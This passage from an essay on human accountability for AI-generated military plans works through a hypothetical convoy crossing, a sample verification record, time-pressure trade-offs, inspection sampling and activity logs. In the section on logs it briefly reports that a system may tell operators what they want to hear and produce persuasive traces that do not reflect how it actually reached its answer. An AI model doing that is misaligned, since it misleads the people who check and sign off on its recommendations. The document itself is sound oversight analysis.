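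*Responsible-AI officers and incident reports.* CSET would have units appoint an officer to share information about AI systems, report mishaps to higher authority, and document software flaws and user mistakes. It compares the job to existing military safety programs. Although this wouldn't have saved the first convoy, it might save one in another brigade, especially if officers also reported near misses, such as a wrong rating that a captain caught in time.

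Rosen and Anderson-Samways also call for legal reviews of decision support as a "means or method of warfare." Such a review could stop a targeting system that would be unlawful no matter how carefully people used it, but it would do nothing about a wrong number in a bridge database.

### A record for the mill bridge

A brigade could combine most of these proposals on one page. The sample below covers the version of the crossing in which a model wrote the plan. It lists only facts that could get somebody killed if they were wrong, and this plan has one such fact.

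| Entry | What the brigade writes |
|---|---|
| Decision and deadline | Route for the ammunition convoy. The general set the deadline: delivery before dawn |
| Recommendation | Mill bridge, three hours faster than the highway bridge. Submitted by the major, 2310 |
| What the software did | Crossing tool, version 4.2, ranked three crossings and wrote the recommendation |
| What the staff checked | The major checked distances and timings |
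| Critical fact | The bridge must carry a 40-ton truck. The tool gives its rating as 60 tons |
| Source and date | Bridge database, survey of November 12. The river flooded on April 3 |
| Who verified it, and how | Nobody yet |
| Disagreement | The captain: do not cross until the engineers confirm the rating |
| First decision | The colonel, 2320: not approved. Captain to call the engineers, major to prepare the highway route |
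| Result of the check | The captain, 2335: engineers' duty officer says they inspected the bridge after the flood and cut the rating to 30 tons |
| Final decision | The colonel, 2340: highway bridge. Ammunition will be three hours late. General informed |
| Correction | The captain, 2350: reported the wrong rating to the database manager |

The most useful words on the page are "Nobody yet." The major can write them without admitting to anything, since the plan isn't final, but the colonel will then find it hard to sign without asking why. The colonel would ask the same question on seeing the two dates, even if the captain had said nothing.

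The record also helps the colonel afterwards, because the general can see why the ammunition was late and that the general's own deadline helped make the mill bridge look attractive. For the strike on the dairy, the critical fact would be that the building still held rockets, and the dates would be those of the last image and the last check for civilians.

### When there is no time

Soldiers waiting for ammunition can die while the captain is on the phone. Suppose bridges like this one fail one time in a hundred, killing four people. Each unchecked crossing then causes 0.04 deaths on average. If a call is certain to reveal a weak bridge, it is worth making unless the delay has more than about a 1 in 25 chance of causing a death. The call is clearly worth making on a quiet night, but it may not be when the company waiting for ammunition is about to be overrun.

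In that case, the colonel should be able to go ahead and record "not checked, no time." The staff can fill in the other entries later, and software can automatically supply the times, the version number and the dates of the records. The colonel does need to know about the gap when deciding. The general can later disagree about whether there was time for a fifteen-minute call, which is much better than arguing about whether anybody thought of making one.

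### When the form becomes a ritual

In June 2025, a few months before she filed her brief with the fabricated quotations, Hersh swore in a declaration in another case that her firm had taken measures to reinforce professional standards, including discussions of diligence and candor. A box marked "AI output verified" could easily prove just as ineffective, with officers ticking it on every plan.

An entry is evidence of judgment only if a careless officer would have had trouble producing it. Careful and careless officers can both tick a box. An officer who never called the engineers would find it harder to write that their duty officer gave a rating of 30 tons at 2335, and an inspector can ring the engineers to check. An officer who invented the call would also risk a charge of making a false official statement.

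Inspectors could recheck a sample of recommendations rather than all of them. If a staff skips the promised check on one recommendation in ten, an inspector who picks 20 at random has about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one unchecked recommendation. Rejection rates could help too, though a colonel who approves 1,000 plans without a change may have a superb staff or may not be reading the plans. Evaluators could find out which by planting a few plans with known errors in the units' certification exercises and counting how many the colonel sends back.

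### What logs can show

Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend keeping a model's "chain-of-thought," the step-by-step text that some models write before they answer. They would also consider requiring suppliers to provide traces that faithfully show how the system reached its answer, and to declare any limits on interpreting the system. Faithfulness is the difficult part. They also warn that a system may tell its operators what they want to hear, and such a system might well write a persuasive trace. The colonel shouldn't treat the trace as the reason for the recommendation unless testers have shown that it usually is.

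Logs are better evidence of what the people did. Code.mil's *Fundamentals for Designing an AI-Augmented Tool Chain*, a Defense Department guide for software developers, recommends keeping and auditing each version of a prompt and logging what the models and agents do. A similar log for the crossing tool would show what the major asked, which bridge record the tool retrieved, whether anyone opened it, and how long the colonel had the plan before signing. The log wouldn't explain the model, but the signature was supposed to be evidence of the colonel's judgment. But a log can prove only that somebody opened a document. Cooper read every page of the Kansas briefs, so a log of his reading would have shown no problem.

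### Records that protect the signer

Officers who expect an inquiry will write for the investigator. The major could list forty caveats, knowing that the colonel would never find the one about the flood and that he himself could point to it later. A limit of, say, three critical facts would make this harder, because the major would have to choose them and would be answerable for leaving out the load rating.

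A nervous staff may instead raise doubts only in conversation, because a written doubt can be used against the colonel at a court-martial. Judges have given lawyers some reason to be open. Choe-Groves spared the lawyer who reported his own mistake, and Elrod wrote that Hersh would probably have faced lesser sanctions if she had been more forthcoming. The general could likewise treat an honest "not checked" much more leniently than a false "checked," and tell the brigade so before anything goes wrong.

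Some self-protection does no harm. If the captain is safer from blame because she called the engineers and wrote down what they said, her interest and the truck drivers' interest are the same. It becomes a problem when officers can get the same protection from wording alone, and the general is unlikely to notice that if the records stay in a file until there is an accident. The general could check by reading ten records a week and phoning one of the people named in them, which would take perhaps an hour.
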